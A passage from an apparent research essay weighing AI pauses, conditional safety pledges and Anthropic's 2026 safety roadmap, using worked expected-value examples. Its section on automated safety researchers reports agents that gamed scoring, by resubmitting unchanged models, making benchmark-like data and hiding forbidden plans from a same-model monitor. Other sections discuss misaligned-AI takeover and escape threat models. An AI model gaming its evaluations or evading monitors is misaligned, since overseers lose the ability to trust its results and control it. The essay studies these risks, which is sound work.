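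The shift also makes pause readiness less valuable. Once safety work has made a failure to pause less damaging, raising q by d is worth 9d instead of 18d, so a 4-point readiness programme is worthwhile only if d is above 0.44. A planner who starts at a q of 0.1 and can do only one of the two should choose the safety work unless readiness would lift q to at least 0.55. That seems a lot to expect of tests and contracts, because a long halt would also need the consent of governments that oppose one.

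### Goals that a company will actually meet

The example assumes the 4 points are money well spent. Karnofsky argues for seeking the most risk reduction per unit of "business pain" partly because poorly chosen measures do harm. Expensive measures with modest benefits take up the time of the people who care most about safety. Staff who find a rule unreasonable try to satisfy its wording and forget its purpose. Colleagues burdened by the rule come to dislike safety work in general, and a company that expects never to pause will need their cooperation for years.

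He saw some of this at Anthropic. The measures for its Level 3 protections were difficult but possible, and people across the company worked on them with urgency. The requirements for the next level were so far out of reach that the company seemed to have a choice between long shots, which would probably waste the effort, and ordinary small improvements. He concluded that a goal motivates people best when it is "ambitious but achievable", just as he would run a 5-kilometre race faster trying for a personal record than for a world record. The company should also choose goals it is unlikely to regret, since a promise to protect one thing very well may take effort from something more useful.

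Anthropic used to derive its goals from what would make the risk low, and now it derives them largely from what its teams think they can do. A weakness of this method is that if those goals fall far short of what would make the risk low, the company can meet all of them and still be in serious danger. Karnofsky accepts this, and says voluntary policies could never make the risk very low on their own.

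Anthropic applies the method in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of dated goals. It introduced the roadmap alongside version 3.0 of its scaling policy, when it dropped the duty to pause. The company hopes that publishing the goals will get departments with different managers and priorities to work together. Anthropic (2026) lists every change, and Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) keeps the old wording, so outsiders can see what happened to the eight original goals.

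| Original goal | Due | Position on 19 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Begin one to three ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | Two begun by 2 April; Anthropic counted their prototypes as broadly complete on 30 September, having moved one deadline from 15 May |
| Report on keeping customer data to detect misuse | 1 April 2026 | Finished on 29 March; no further goal set |
| Policy proposals for governments | 1 July 2026 | Counted as met by 8 July |
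| Uphold Claude's Constitution, the published principles for its models' behaviour | 1 October 2026 | Partly done, then retired |
| An in-house method for finding jailbreaks that matches outside bounty hunters | 1 January 2027 | Met on 6 October |
| Automated investigation of attacks | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Central records and AI monitoring of all critical AI development | 1 January 2027 | Open |
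| Broad improvement in security | 1 July 2027 | Open; two areas added |

By its own account, Anthropic met four of the eight goals, partly met and retired one, and still had time to meet the other three. The best-documented success is an automated system that searches for jailbreaks in Anthropic's biological weapons filters. Anthropic compared it with the bounty hunters it pays to attack the same filters. Across 24 question-and-filter pairs, the system beat the best human submission 23 times and tied once. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounty programmes had taken weeks to months. A developer can run such a system on every new filter without delaying a release, and the result is easier to check than most safety claims because the system was compared with people trying to win money.

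The security projects show the value of flexible dates. In May, Anthropic (2026) postponed a study of networks cut off from the internet so that staff could work on improving security broadly. It doubted that such networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototypes and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It had done little of the planned work on physical security.

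The retired goal concerned alignment, which the worked example depends on most. Anthropic had promised to check its training data for conflicts with the Constitution and to test its alignment audits thoroughly, partly by seeing whether they could detect models it had deliberately misaligned. It ran the data check, found nothing its existing reviews had missed, and no longer runs it routinely. It tested the audits less extensively than it had intended. The company says it is reconsidering which goals work best for alignment, but in October its list had no dated alignment goal. However, the planned monitoring would look for troubling behaviour by AI systems as well as by people.

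Anthropic thinks its systems could plausibly automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027, but the deadline for its broad security goal is July 2027. If both dates hold, the company will have the capability some months before it meets the security goal, and its present policy does not require it to wait.

Outsiders disagree about how much the Roadmap constrains Anthropic. Williams and Freund think it makes the company's progress easier to judge than the vague standards it replaced, but they note that Anthropic sets the goals and judges its own progress. They would like Anthropic to commit to minimum staffing or spending on the goals. A review of the new policy, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, found the Roadmap "mostly very high level" and unlikely to change much of what the company would have done anyway. The record since then supports both views, because Anthropic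 finished real projects and reported its shortfalls but also decided for itself when a partly finished goal no longer counted.

### AI systems that do safety research

Leaving a goal open-ended matters less if someone can do a great deal of alignment research cheaply. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether AI agents can do this. Two of the three authors are affiliated with Anthropic, whose models did the research.

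The experiment covered ten kinds of bad behaviour that researchers already know how to measure, including deception, giving in to a user's false beliefs, and obeying instructions hidden in a document. For each one, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix a small open model. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method, and wrote a short paper on it before seeing any results. After another copy of Opus 4.8 approved the code, the agent trained the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics chip. A separate program scored the model, and the agents shared their results and repeated the process for up to 48 hours.

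Methods were scored by the share of the gap to perfect behaviour that they closed, so raising good behaviour on a benchmark from 40 to 70 per cent would close half the gap. The program combined the shares from three to five benchmarks using the geometric mean. Closing half the gap on two benchmarks and 2 per cent on a third would score 17 per cent, compared with 34 for an ordinary average. Agents therefore gained little by improving on one test alone. They never saw the test questions and could not copy answers from a stronger model. Methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions were disqualified.

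For all ten behaviours, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents did not know about. The improvement persisted when the researchers applied a selected method to models up to 4.7 times the size. It also appeared in nearly all of the automated audits, in which an AI system converses with the model and tries to provoke the bad behaviour. When agents optimised for only one benchmark, the results did not carry over.

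Chen and colleagues then asked 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety to propose methods for the same benchmarks, with up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven behaviours that people wrote proposals for, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so. Running five agents for that long would have cost about $130, excluding chips, at about $4 an hour each. Chen and colleagues paid the human researchers $150 an hour. The comparison favours the agents, because each person had one attempt and the agents' score was the best of roughly 150. Giving agents a human idea to start from made no difference to their results.

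In the test closest to real practice, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable production model, that had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours it tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best set, with only about 2,400 examples, brought the model to 65 per cent on an alignment audit, compared with 72 per cent for the released version after Anthropic's full training. However, Sonnet 5 was optimising for that same audit, so the comparison gives little evidence about behaviour the audit does not cover.

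A monitor flagged 39 of the agents' 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent, as cheating. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score. In others, it made training data resembling the benchmark or disguised a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of these attempts became a reported method. The monitor and the agents were both Opus 4.8, so the count includes only cheating that the model can recognise in its own work. Chen and colleagues also say that the agents were not trying hard to escape detection. An agent that tried harder could tamper with the scoring or hide poor results.

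This kind of research pays off without a pause when it targets failures that someone can already measure. A company could run it before each release, and could use it on newly reported failures too, since Chen and colleagues suggest building tools that turn a few transcripts of bad behaviour into a test. But the hard part of alignment is probably the failures that have no benchmark, or that appear only in agents working for days, where each experiment is slow. Chen and colleagues expect that alignment may then improve more slowly than capability. They also did not check whether the gains survive extensive further training on other tasks, as they would need to in a company that never pauses development.

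In the worked example, the evidence therefore does more to reduce the 30 per cent chance that alignment proves hard than to raise the 20 points that follow if it does. With the same cost of 4, cutting that chance to below 17.5 per cent would make continuing better than stopping, even for a planner certain that no pause would come.

### Plans for different levels of political will

How much safety work anyone can do also depends on who is willing to fund it. In October 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research sorted plans by political will and labeled them A to D. He later co-wrote *AI 2040*, a scenario that develops the most demanding of these plans.

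*AI 2040*, by the AI Futures Project, describes Plan A, in which the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, from 2030 to 2040. The project presents this as a recommendation, not a prediction. Companies would develop AI slowly and openly for about a decade, according to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) interview with co-author Daniel Kokotajlo, and governments would have to negotiate and enforce a treaty. Research on aligning and controlling AI would continue, and *A short summary of AI 2040* contrasts this slowdown with a complete and permanent pause, which the project calls Plan S. Most of what Plan A asks for would not pay off without a slowdown, but its first step, building strong controls on AI systems and constantly trying to break them, would help anyway.

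Plan B assumes that the US government will help American companies gain a longer lead, without a treaty. Plan C relies on a single responsible company that leads by one to twelve months. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* describes what Greenblatt and his co-author Thomas Larsen would have this company do. The company would use AI systems for safety research as soon as they are good enough, and keep scaling until they could take over all AI research. It would then pause and use most of its lead to make them trustworthy, before deliberately handing them control of further development. Meanwhile, it would use AI to persuade governments and rivals to allow more time, for example by demonstrating the danger or designing better ways to verify an agreement.

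Even Plan C includes a conditional pause, and Greenblatt and Larsen expect companies to act less reasonably than the plan asks. They think companies will scale past the right stopping point and gradually lose control as AI systems come to work too fast for people to follow. They consider a takeover by misaligned AI "arguably the most likely outcome" even if the company follows the plan. They say a company could instead stop scaling, let others overtake it, and give its safety research to whoever leads, but they doubt that chief executives would allow it.

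Plan D is the only one of the four that assumes no pause at all. The leading company keeps scaling, and its safety team cannot stop it. Buck Shlegeris's *Ten people on the inside* (2025) describes a version where ten employees worry about misaligned AI at a company where most of their colleagues don't. They have little influence, so their measures must need few resources and must not make anyone else's job harder, or colleagues will undo them. Shlegeris proposes that they gather evidence of danger, reduce the chance that an AI system escapes, and do alignment research to produce a model that people could safely rely on.

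He imagines them having 3 per cent of the company's computing power. Commenters thought this was far too high. Ten people among a thousand researchers would get 1 per cent by headcount, and one commenter with experience at Google put the likely share at 0.3 per cent because the company would value their work less. The same commenter argued that almost nothing useful can be done without affecting other people's work, though monitoring AI use inside the company after the fact might come close. Companies also limit what teams know about each other, and management may conclude that worried people cause trouble and stop hiring them.

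The study of automated researchers makes the computing constraint look less severe. Each behaviour took about 150 half-hour training runs, or 75 hours on one chip, which even 0.3 per cent of a frontier developer's computers would easily cover. The target models were tiny by frontier standards, so the same work on a frontier model would need much more computing power. However much they had, the ten would still need permission to put a fix into the company's main model.

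Plan D requires the most from people outside the company. They would far outnumber the ten insiders, and Shlegeris wants them to do research that the insiders can simply import. If one careless company leads, more careful companies behind it should prioritize work that the leader could adopt. If several companies are level, the insiders at a careless one should concentrate on preventing disaster there and leave public research to others. He usually advises worried staff against leaving companies that have few safety people, but not against leaving Anthropic, which he thinks has many. Other plans offer outsiders less guidance. Redwood Research's *Planning for Extreme AI Risks*, for instance, addresses a single responsible developer and does not directly apply to governments, non-profits or independent researchers.

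### If alignment is very hard

Safety measures that take few resources may achieve very little in the cases that matter most. Kokotajlo thinks people can probably solve alignment, but not in three months, and his overall view is "No, we are not going to solve these problems in time" (*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*). Under Plan A, a slowdown could become an indefinite pause if alignment remained unsolved, but a company that never pauses lacks that protection. If Kokotajlo is right, the 50 in the worked example should be nearer to 20, and the case for shifting effort weakens quickly.

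| Worth of "hard and not paused" after the safety work, before its cost | Shifting beats waiting if q is | Shifting beats stopping if q is | Best of the three when q is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | below 56% | above 11% | 11% to 56% |
| 45 | below 47% | above 24% | 24% to 47% |
| 40 | below 33% | above 33% | never |
| 35 | below 11% | above 41% | never |
| 30 or less | never | above 47% or more | never |

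If the figure is 40 and q is one third, waiting, stopping and shifting are all worth 82. If the figure is below 40, either waiting or stopping is better than shifting, whatever q is. A funder or regulator who cannot make the company stop only needs shifting to be better than waiting, which requires a figure above about 35 if q is 0.1.

In Karnofsky's view, each safety improvement reduces the danger a little, so a result of 50, halfway between 20 and 80, makes sense. He rejects the idea that success follows a "logistic curve", on which the world either adopts dramatically better safety measures or is almost sure to meet disaster. Someone who does believe in all-or-nothing outcomes can read the 50 as an even chance that safety work succeeds and yields 80, the same as a pause. On that reading, a company that could stop should prefer shifting effort only if the chance of success is above one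 third. For an outsider facing a q of 0.1, the threshold is about one quarter.

Nobody has evidence that would establish this probability. One third looks optimistic for the hard cases, because the automated research succeeded on failures with good benchmarks, which are probably the easier ones, and Greenblatt and Larsen are pessimistic even about a company that spends months on the problem. The work's security and misuse safeguards would also help if alignment turns out to be easy. If they added 2 points in that case, the programme's average loss would fall from 4 points to 2.6, and the outsider's required figure would fall from about 35 to about 30.

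A smaller benefit is enough to justify a programme that costs less. If the cost is 1 instead of 4, the outsider needs the safety work to raise the worst outcome only from 20 to about 24. Incident reports and routine checks on training data may well cost that little. Moving a large share of a company's best researchers costs more, so whoever proposes it should be able to say which unmeasured failures they expect to find.

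What pessimism about alignment implies for people depends on the options they have. If alignment has a 50 per cent chance of being hard, safety work raises the worst outcome only to 30, and q is 0.1, then waiting is worth 63 and shifting effort is worth 63.5. An outsider should therefore still support the work, though its advantage is small. A company could instead stop at once, which is worth 82, so if it shares this pessimism it has little reason to settle for 63.5.

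## Stopping or slowing earlier instead of waiting for a trigger

A developer that stops immediately never learns whether it needed to stop. Like Hammond's abstainer, it gives up something it wants now because it expects someone to choose badly later. The argument for stopping immediately has four steps.

1. The best time to stop may be later than today.
2. When that time comes, the people in charge may not stop.
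3. A stop or a slowdown may be possible today.
4. Anyone who wants one should therefore press for it today, even if today is too early.

The second step is the best supported by events in 2026, when no company planned a halt in training much longer than six weeks. The conclusion also depends on two assumptions missing from the list, that stopping is better than the planner's other options and that the stop will last.

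In the worked example, stopping now beats waiting if q is below one third, but it beats shifting effort into safety work only if q is below one ninth. The second threshold is much lower because safety work offsets much of the loss that makes waiting unattractive. If nobody ever paused, a developer that waited would end up 6 points worse off than one that stopped, but a developer that had shifted effort would be only 1 point worse off.

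These results depend heavily on valuing a stop at 82. It might be worth less if rivals carried on and more if they followed.

| Worth of stopping now | Better than waiting if q is | Better than shifting effort if q is |
|---|---|---|
| 78 | below 11% | never |
| 80 | below 22% | never |
| 82 | below 33% | below 11% |
| 84 | below 44% | below 33% |
| 86 | below 56% | below 56% |

### Why the best time may be later

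The main reason to wait is that researchers learn more from better models. In a 2023 debate about pausing, a researcher at an AI company compared an immediate ban on anything more powerful than GPT-4, then the leading model, with a pause that would begin when a model failed a safety test, for example by showing it could do 80 per cent of the tasks involved in replicating itself, with 80 per cent reliability. The researcher preferred the later pause because it would give safety researchers stronger models to work with and would probably last longer, since clearer evidence of danger would make people more willing to stop. Nobody would have to give up something they were already doing, either. The researcher granted that an immediate ban was easier to explain to the public and harder for companies to game.

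Karnofsky similarly wrote, in the discussion under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that a global pause in 2023 would have been worse than one at the point where Anthropic's first policy called for it. He thought the world would have lost many chances to do useful alignment research and learn about AI, and he saw almost no reduction in catastrophic risk in return. But in October 2023 he had written in *We’re Not Ready*, "If it were all up to me, the world would pause now". He thought then that researchers could already learn a huge amount from existing models, and that nobody could rule out a modest scale-up producing catastrophically dangerous ones.

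Karnofsky is probably right about how a 2023 pause would have turned out, since the models that followed did not cause a catastrophe. But that does not mean pausing would have been a mistake given the evidence at the time, just as it isn't foolish to insure a house that never burns down. He says he is judging with hindsight, which people deciding now do not have.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, took the other side in that discussion, but he also thought the ideal time to stop was late. He did not think a short pause at any time in the last few years would have been useful on its own, and he would have chosen to halt at roughly the capabilities he expected in early 2027. He still concluded that people should try to stop as soon as possible, because the world was "nowhere near coordinating a global pause within the next year". The two men disagree more about what to ask for before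 the ideal time than about when that time is.

Habryka's conclusion depends on how long a halt takes to arrange. Governments would have to want one, work out how to monitor chips, negotiate, and probably allow time before the rules took effect. In September 2026 Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a swarm of misaligned agents could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers and perhaps do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. If he is right, negotiations that take two years would finish too late, even if the best moment to stop is still a year away. This is a good reason to start arranging a halt now, but a weaker reason to stop now, since a company can halt its own training within days.

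If a pause comes late, the AI systems available by then may also be little help in deciding how to use it. That decision would require philosophy and long-range strategy, but AI systems learn fastest where a computer can check the answer, so they may speed up coding and AI research long before they speed up those subjects. The automated alignment research described earlier is consistent with this concern, since it succeeded on failures that people could already measure.

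### Whether stopping gets harder

The figure of 82 assumes that the developer stays stopped. Hammond's story ends when the person abstains, but a developer that has stopped can start again, under the same pressures that would have made a later pause fail. Suppose a stop that collapses is worth 74, slightly less than never stopping, because the developer has lost its lead and now rushes. With q at 0.1, stopping is then better than waiting only if the stop has at least a 48 per cent chance of holding, and better than shifting effort only if that chance is about 99 per cent. Someone who gives a later long halt a 10 per cent chance therefore needs a reason to think an early one is much more likely to last in order to justify stopping early.

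In *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, Dickens (2026) gives several reasons for that view. AI that matches people would be so valuable that companies and their lobbyists would resist any halt. Systems that can speed up safety research can also speed up capabilities research, probably by more, because progress there is easier to measure. If someone in a garage with a good model can do work that used to take a team of PhDs, inspectors will struggle to find secret projects. Dickens also doubts that a leading company would judge the risk rationally at the last minute, when pausing means a certain loss and carrying on means only a possible one.

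He concedes that the public already dislikes AI and may dislike it much more if it takes people's jobs, and that this dislike could outweigh the money. Evidence of danger might have the same effect. Paul Christiano, who founded the research group that METR grew out of, argued in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* that a pause would be much more feasible once there were good safety standards and significant evidence of hazardous capabilities, though he did not know whether it would be feasible even then.

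In 2026 the money at stake grew enormously, but the break-ins also made companies more willing to pause for a few weeks. According to Alberto, Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all supported Amodei's call to slow down. So Dickens's claim has been wrong so far about short pauses, though it may still be right about long ones, because no company has offered one and President Trump rejected even a slowdown when he already knew about the break-ins.

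Whether a stop is possible today depends on who would carry it out. Anthropic's November delay had no trigger, so a company can evidently slow down early if its leaders want to. Governments can sometimes move fast too. Some people cited the American government's recent restrictions on the release of new models as proof of this in a discussion of the case for pausing as soon as possible. Others replied that blocking releases while development continues may be worse than useless, because it gives outsiders less chance to examine the models.

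A funder or campaigner can only try to persuade the company. If q is 0.1 and the company would otherwise wait, persuading it to stop gains 4.2 points and persuading it to shift effort gains 4.1. Because the gains are so close, they should ask for whichever the company is more likely to grant. Anthropic moved staff into safety work within weeks, but no frontier developer has agreed to stop for a year. A campaign for an immediate stop therefore needs some further benefit to justify it.

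### An early pause as practice

Habryka would have supported an earlier pause primarily because it "would have made future pauses much more likely". Katja Grace, whose case for pausing as soon as possible Dickens extends, argues more generally that doing something once usually makes it much easier to do again, and that people should not be trying the most important action in the world for the first time when it matters. She doubts that an early pause would use up limited goodwill. She thinks the public dislikes AI but feels powerless, and would turn against it more actively after seeing that institutions can control it.

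For a planner who would otherwise wait, a short pause that loses 1 point is worthwhile if it raises q by more than one eighteenth, or about 6 percentage points. For a planner who has already shifted effort into safety work, the pause must raise q by more than about 11 percentage points. An early pause could therefore be worthwhile as preparation even if nobody learned anything useful during it.

Practising with an early pause could also make a later one less likely. Governments learned a great deal from the Covid pandemic, but the restrictions also created organised opposition, and some people now judge them more harshly than they did at the time. Defenders of an early AI pause answer that most people would hardly notice it, unlike a lockdown. That is a fair point about voters, but investors, chip makers and the AI companies' customers would have more reason to organise. If China caught up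 during the pause, or if it ended with nothing to show, opponents of the next one would have a strong argument. One supporter of a pause put the odds at about 50–50 that pausing early makes a later pause more likely. At those odds, if the possible rise and fall in q were the same size, they would cancel out, leaving only the pause's drawbacks.

OpenAI and Anthropic provide a small test of whether practice helps. Both paused in August and went further in the autumn, as Grace would expect. But OpenAI had a new incident to respond to, and Amodei had changed his mind about pace, so practice may have had little to do with their later steps. Neither company practised the hardest parts of a pause, such as checking on rivals or agreeing with them when to restart.

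### What stopping too soon costs

In the example, stopping now loses 18 points whenever alignment would have proved easy, which happens 70 per cent of the time. Some of that loss is in human lives. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right, many people who could have been saved would die because of a stop that proved unnecessary. Even if he is far too optimistic about the cures, this is still some reason against stopping.

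A halt can also lead to a sudden jump in effective compute when it ends. If a law bans only the largest training runs, companies will go on buying chips and improving their methods. Forecasters have estimated that in recent years the computing power used in the largest runs grew roughly 4.5-fold a year, and that better methods were worth roughly another threefold. At those rates, the first run after a one-year ban could use 13.5 times as much effective compute as the last one before it. That jump would skip almost two of the tests that Anthropic's 2023 policy required and exceed its sixfold margin.

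Regulators could prevent the jump by making companies scale up in steps after the ban, if the law allowed for this from the start. A wider ban would also prevent it. The global pause Karnofsky described in *We're Not Ready* covered work on algorithms and production of the most useful chips, and he thought the right amount of time to spend in pauses and small scale-ups might be decades. But a wider ban would face more opposition. One reader warned that a hardware pause of more than ten years would in effect dismantle the chip designer Nvidia, with huge job losses.

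Some opponents fear that a halt would never end. They cite nuclear power, which they believe was stopped almost permanently by regulators whose only incentive was to prevent accidents. Karnofsky worried instead that a halt would end too easily, because people would decide that its advocates had "cried wolf".

All these drawbacks are worse if rivals continue. Karnofsky feared that a pause would have so many loopholes that it worked as an honour system, in which the people most concerned about the risks would leave AI development and the least concerned would race ahead. Google's behaviour illustrates this fear. According to Freedom Bunker, Google's Logan Kilpatrick said in September 2026 that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement, and it kept releasing models through the autumn.

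A company that falls behind may also lose influence. In his November essay, Amodei described a "Race to the Top", in which a careful company pulls others towards better practices, partly because recruits tell the companies they turn down why they chose it. He says this works better for the company in the lead, although leading also accelerates the field. thezvi points out, and Amodei admits in a footnote, that it also works from second place, so the lead may matter less than it seems.

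He also thinks the danger of China overtaking is more manageable than Amodei suggests, and asks Amodei whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant party joined it. The answer would show how much of Amodei's objection is about rivals. If Amodei would still reject a pause, better verification could not change his mind.

### Slowing growth without a halt

Many measures would slow AI without stopping it. Habryka's list includes direct liability for harm, taxes on chips, extensive audits, licences for developers and moratoriums on new data centres. He thinks the aim should always have been to slow development in steps until it had, in practice, paused. He would judge each measure by how much it slows the growth of capabilities today and how well it prepares governments to slow it further. These measures do not wait for a dangerous test result, so they do not depend on anyone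 keeping a promise when that is hardest, though a later government can repeal them.

Limits on data centres would probably delay dangerous capabilities the most. If those capabilities are two years away at the growth rates above, and computing power stopped growing while methods kept improving threefold a year, the two years would become about 4.7. But AI now helps to improve AI, and if the near-doubling of pace that METR found at Anthropic applied to methods, they would improve about ninefold a year and the two years would become only about 3.4. Having fewer chips would also slow the improvement of methods, because companies could run fewer experiments. But a moratorium on new data centres would not freeze computing power for training, because companies could move chips to training from serving customers.

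Even the smaller gain is in the range of the "extra year or two" that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the risk, but Anthropic's own six-week delay is not. Häggström compares the situation to driving at 90 kilometres an hour near the Grand Canyon in thick fog. He says that Amodei's concrete offer amounts to slowing to 85, and writes, "You need to stop the car!" The comparison holds if nobody can detect the danger until it is too late, but if tests can give some warning, slowing down leaves more time to stop. The comparison also leaves out competitors, which matter a good deal to a company and much less to a government that could stop them all.

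A modest slowdown can do well in the worked example when added to safety work. Suppose it lowers the value of every outcome by a further 1.5 points, and the extra time raises the worst outcome, before deductions, from 50 to 60. Safety work plus the slowdown is then worth 82.5 + 6q, which is better than stopping at any q and better than waiting if q is below 54 per cent. The 10-point gain is a guess. If q is 10 per cent, the slowdown would have to raise the worst outcome by about 5.6 points to make up for the 1.5 points lost.

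Liability is easier to obtain than a moratorium because much liability law already exists. Habryka sees liability as an immediate tax on AI development that would fall most heavily on more competent future systems. In November, Amodei wrote that AI companies should be responsible for harm when they fail to take reasonable care, and that complying with new AI laws should not protect them from lawsuits. He and thezvi agree that liability alone cannot ensure safety. No company can pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth, so the threat of damages does least to prevent the dangers that most justify a pause.

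Karnofsky thinks Habryka's approach has done worse politically than his own. He replied that he had seen roughly no appetite for limiting the size of training runs, and that the disappointing politics of AI counted even more strongly against movements to pause now than against conditional plans. He pointed to California's safety law SB 53 and the European Union's Code of Practice for AI, both of which resemble company safety policies. Habryka cited the liability provisions in SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed, and calls by Senator Sanders and others for a moratorium on data centres. He acknowledged that many people supported the moratorium because of environmental worries he considered confused.

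Karnofsky is right about which ideas became law, but by Habryka's standard those laws achieved little because they hardly slow anyone down. A commenter who had disagreed with Habryka about company policies in 2023 wrote in the same discussion that Habryka's perspective had "aged better than mine". By the end of November, the chief executive of Karnofsky's company was asking Congress for a speed limit that would apply whether or not a test had found danger.

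## Whether pledges that may not be kept give false reassurance

Funders, campaigners and safety staff decide how hard to press for other protection partly by how far they trust developers to stop later. A pledge gives them false reassurance if they trust it more than it deserves and do less as a result. A pledge that nobody believes may be worthless, but it doesn't reassure anyone, and misplaced trust doesn't reduce protection if the people who hold it would have done nothing anyway.

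A pledge can make a pause more likely and still leave everyone worse off. In the worked example, suppose a company has a 10 per cent chance of pausing if alignment proves hard (q = 0.1). Observers who know this cannot make the company stop today, so they press it to move staff and computers into safety work, which is worth 81.9. The company then promises to pause. The promise is partly sincere and raises q to 0.2, but the observers come to believe that q is 0.9. Waiting then looks better to them than safety work, so they stop pressing. The outcome is now worth 76 + 18 × 0.2, or 79.6, which is 2.3 points lower than before the promise.

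| Case | True q | Believed q | What observers do | Worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pledge | 0.1 | 0.1 | Press for safety work | 81.9 |
| Pledge, judged correctly | 0.2 | 0.2 | Press for safety work | 82.8 |
| Pledge, somewhat overrated | 0.2 | 0.5 | Press for safety work | 82.8 |
| Pledge, greatly overrated | 0.2 | 0.9 | Wait | 79.6 |
| Stronger pledge, greatly overrated | 0.33 | 0.9 | Wait | 81.9 |

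A pledge does harm by changing what observers choose to do. They prefer waiting only if they believe q is above five ninths, or about 0.56. If they believe q is 0.5 when it is really 0.2, they are badly wrong but keep pressing, and the pledge does some good. If they believe q is 0.9, they wait, and the pledge does harm unless it raises the true q to about 0.33. Even then they miss a better option, because safety work with a q of 0.33 would have been worth about 84.

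A company that publishes a pledge cannot know how people will take it. With these numbers, the pledge improves the outcome by 0.9 if observers judge it soberly and worsens it by 2.3 if they relax, so it does harm on average if the chance that they relax is above 28 per cent. The loss also depends on how much protection the neglected safety work would have given. If that work would have raised the worst outcome only to 35 instead of 50, pressing for it would have been barely better than waiting in the first place, and the pledge would be an improvement however much people overrated it.

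### What people say Anthropic told them

The best-documented case is Anthropic's scaling policy, from which the company removed the promise to pause in February 2026. Oliver Habryka says that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company in advance. Others, he says, told him at events that Anthropic was aiming for security against state-backed hackers and was ready to pause if it could not achieve it. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by thezvi, collects these accounts, along with an exchange that Habryka regards as typical. When someone complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a senior employee, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic could not have read the document.

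Hubinger has since defended his answer, saying that he was addressing a claim about the text, which did set out the conditions, and not predicting that the text would stay the same. Habryka compares this to a website that tells a worried user that its privacy policy forbids sharing private messages, then changes the policy and shares them. Hubinger is right that the trigger was in the document. But the critic had asked when Anthropic would *actually* pause, which is a question about q, and a company can write a clear trigger that it is unlikely to act on. Hubinger also thought there was a substantial chance that the policy would one day force a pause. Habryka set up a prediction market on the question, and by April 2026 it stood at about zero.

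Ruben Bloom says Anthropic employees told him in 2022 that the company was committed to not pushing the frontier of AI capabilities, and offered this as a reason to worry less. Once that commitment had lapsed, he says, they pointed to the scaling policy instead. thezvi also had the impression that Anthropic would not push the frontier, and argues that the company must have known how many people shared it. According to thezvi, people were making major life decisions because of it, and there was no sign that anyone had tried to correct them.

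In the discussion under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky replied that such claims probably had some truth to them, but that he had seen surprisingly few "tangible specifics" about who promised what and who made important plans because of it. The evidence he had seen was mostly Hubinger's comment. He could not remember coming across such assurances himself, though he had been at Anthropic for only about a year.

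He has a point, because most of the people who have come forward were not reassured by the promise. Habryka told employees at the time that security against states was unachievable and that Anthropic would probably change the requirement before having to meet it. Bloom says he had predicted years earlier that competition would erode the commitments. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of the AI companies, says he never believed the policy at all. Their accounts are good evidence of what employees said but poor evidence that anyone relied on it. Better evidence of reliance would come from recruits who joined because of the promise, or from donors and campaigners who held back because of it. Some of the recruits may be reluctant to speak, since they probably own Anthropic shares.

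There is better evidence that people rely on pledges indirectly. Habryka recalls talking to people who thought the United States had to beat China to advanced AI. When he objected that China would steal the model, they answered that Anthropic had committed to preventing that, so it must be possible. If his memory is accurate, a pledge about security was making people more comfortable with a race. Another participant, who had discussed the highest levels of AI security with funders and policy groups, had never heard anyone there cite Anthropic's policy. Habryka replied that he meant people who did not work in computer security, who are also the most likely to take such a pledge on trust.

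According to Karnofsky, Anthropic's staff disagreed about what the security pledge covered. Some thought the Level 3 standard meant that even a skilled employee with authorised access could not steal a model's weights, and others thought it excluded that case. He thinks the first reading was unrealistic in the time available, and that Anthropic would probably have met the second without some of its most elaborate measures. An outsider who heard about the standard from someone with the first view would have overrated Anthropic's protection, even though nobody had lied.

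Habryka estimates that about 60 per cent of the talent and money in AI safety went into plans built on conditional commitments, with organisations such as METR supplying the tests and people inside companies and governments supplying the promises. He wishes the people involved had pressed instead for laws that slow AI directly. The head of METR replied that only two or three of its staff had been doing technical safety work full-time before they joined. Another participant then listed 14 staff who had been around the field for years. Karnofsky answered that the emphasis on testing began before the scaling policies and did not depend on them.

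Nobody has properly counted how much safety work the pledges shaped. Habryka first suggested that the scaling policy had shaped most safety work at Anthropic, but during the discussion he lowered his estimate to 15 to 20 per cent. Much of the work was also useful without a pause. METR now examines Anthropic from the inside, which it could hardly do without the expertise it built up in those years. So if the pledges did draw people into testing, the loss is the difference in value between that work and whatever they would have done instead.

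### Pledges in place of law

Voluntary restraint can also persuade people that they do not need a law. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) presents an economic model in which consumers must bear a cost to enter politics and obtain regulation. Just as an established firm can keep competitors out of a market by making entry less rewarding, firms in the model keep consumers out of politics by treating them better, so that regulation would add too little to be worth a campaign.

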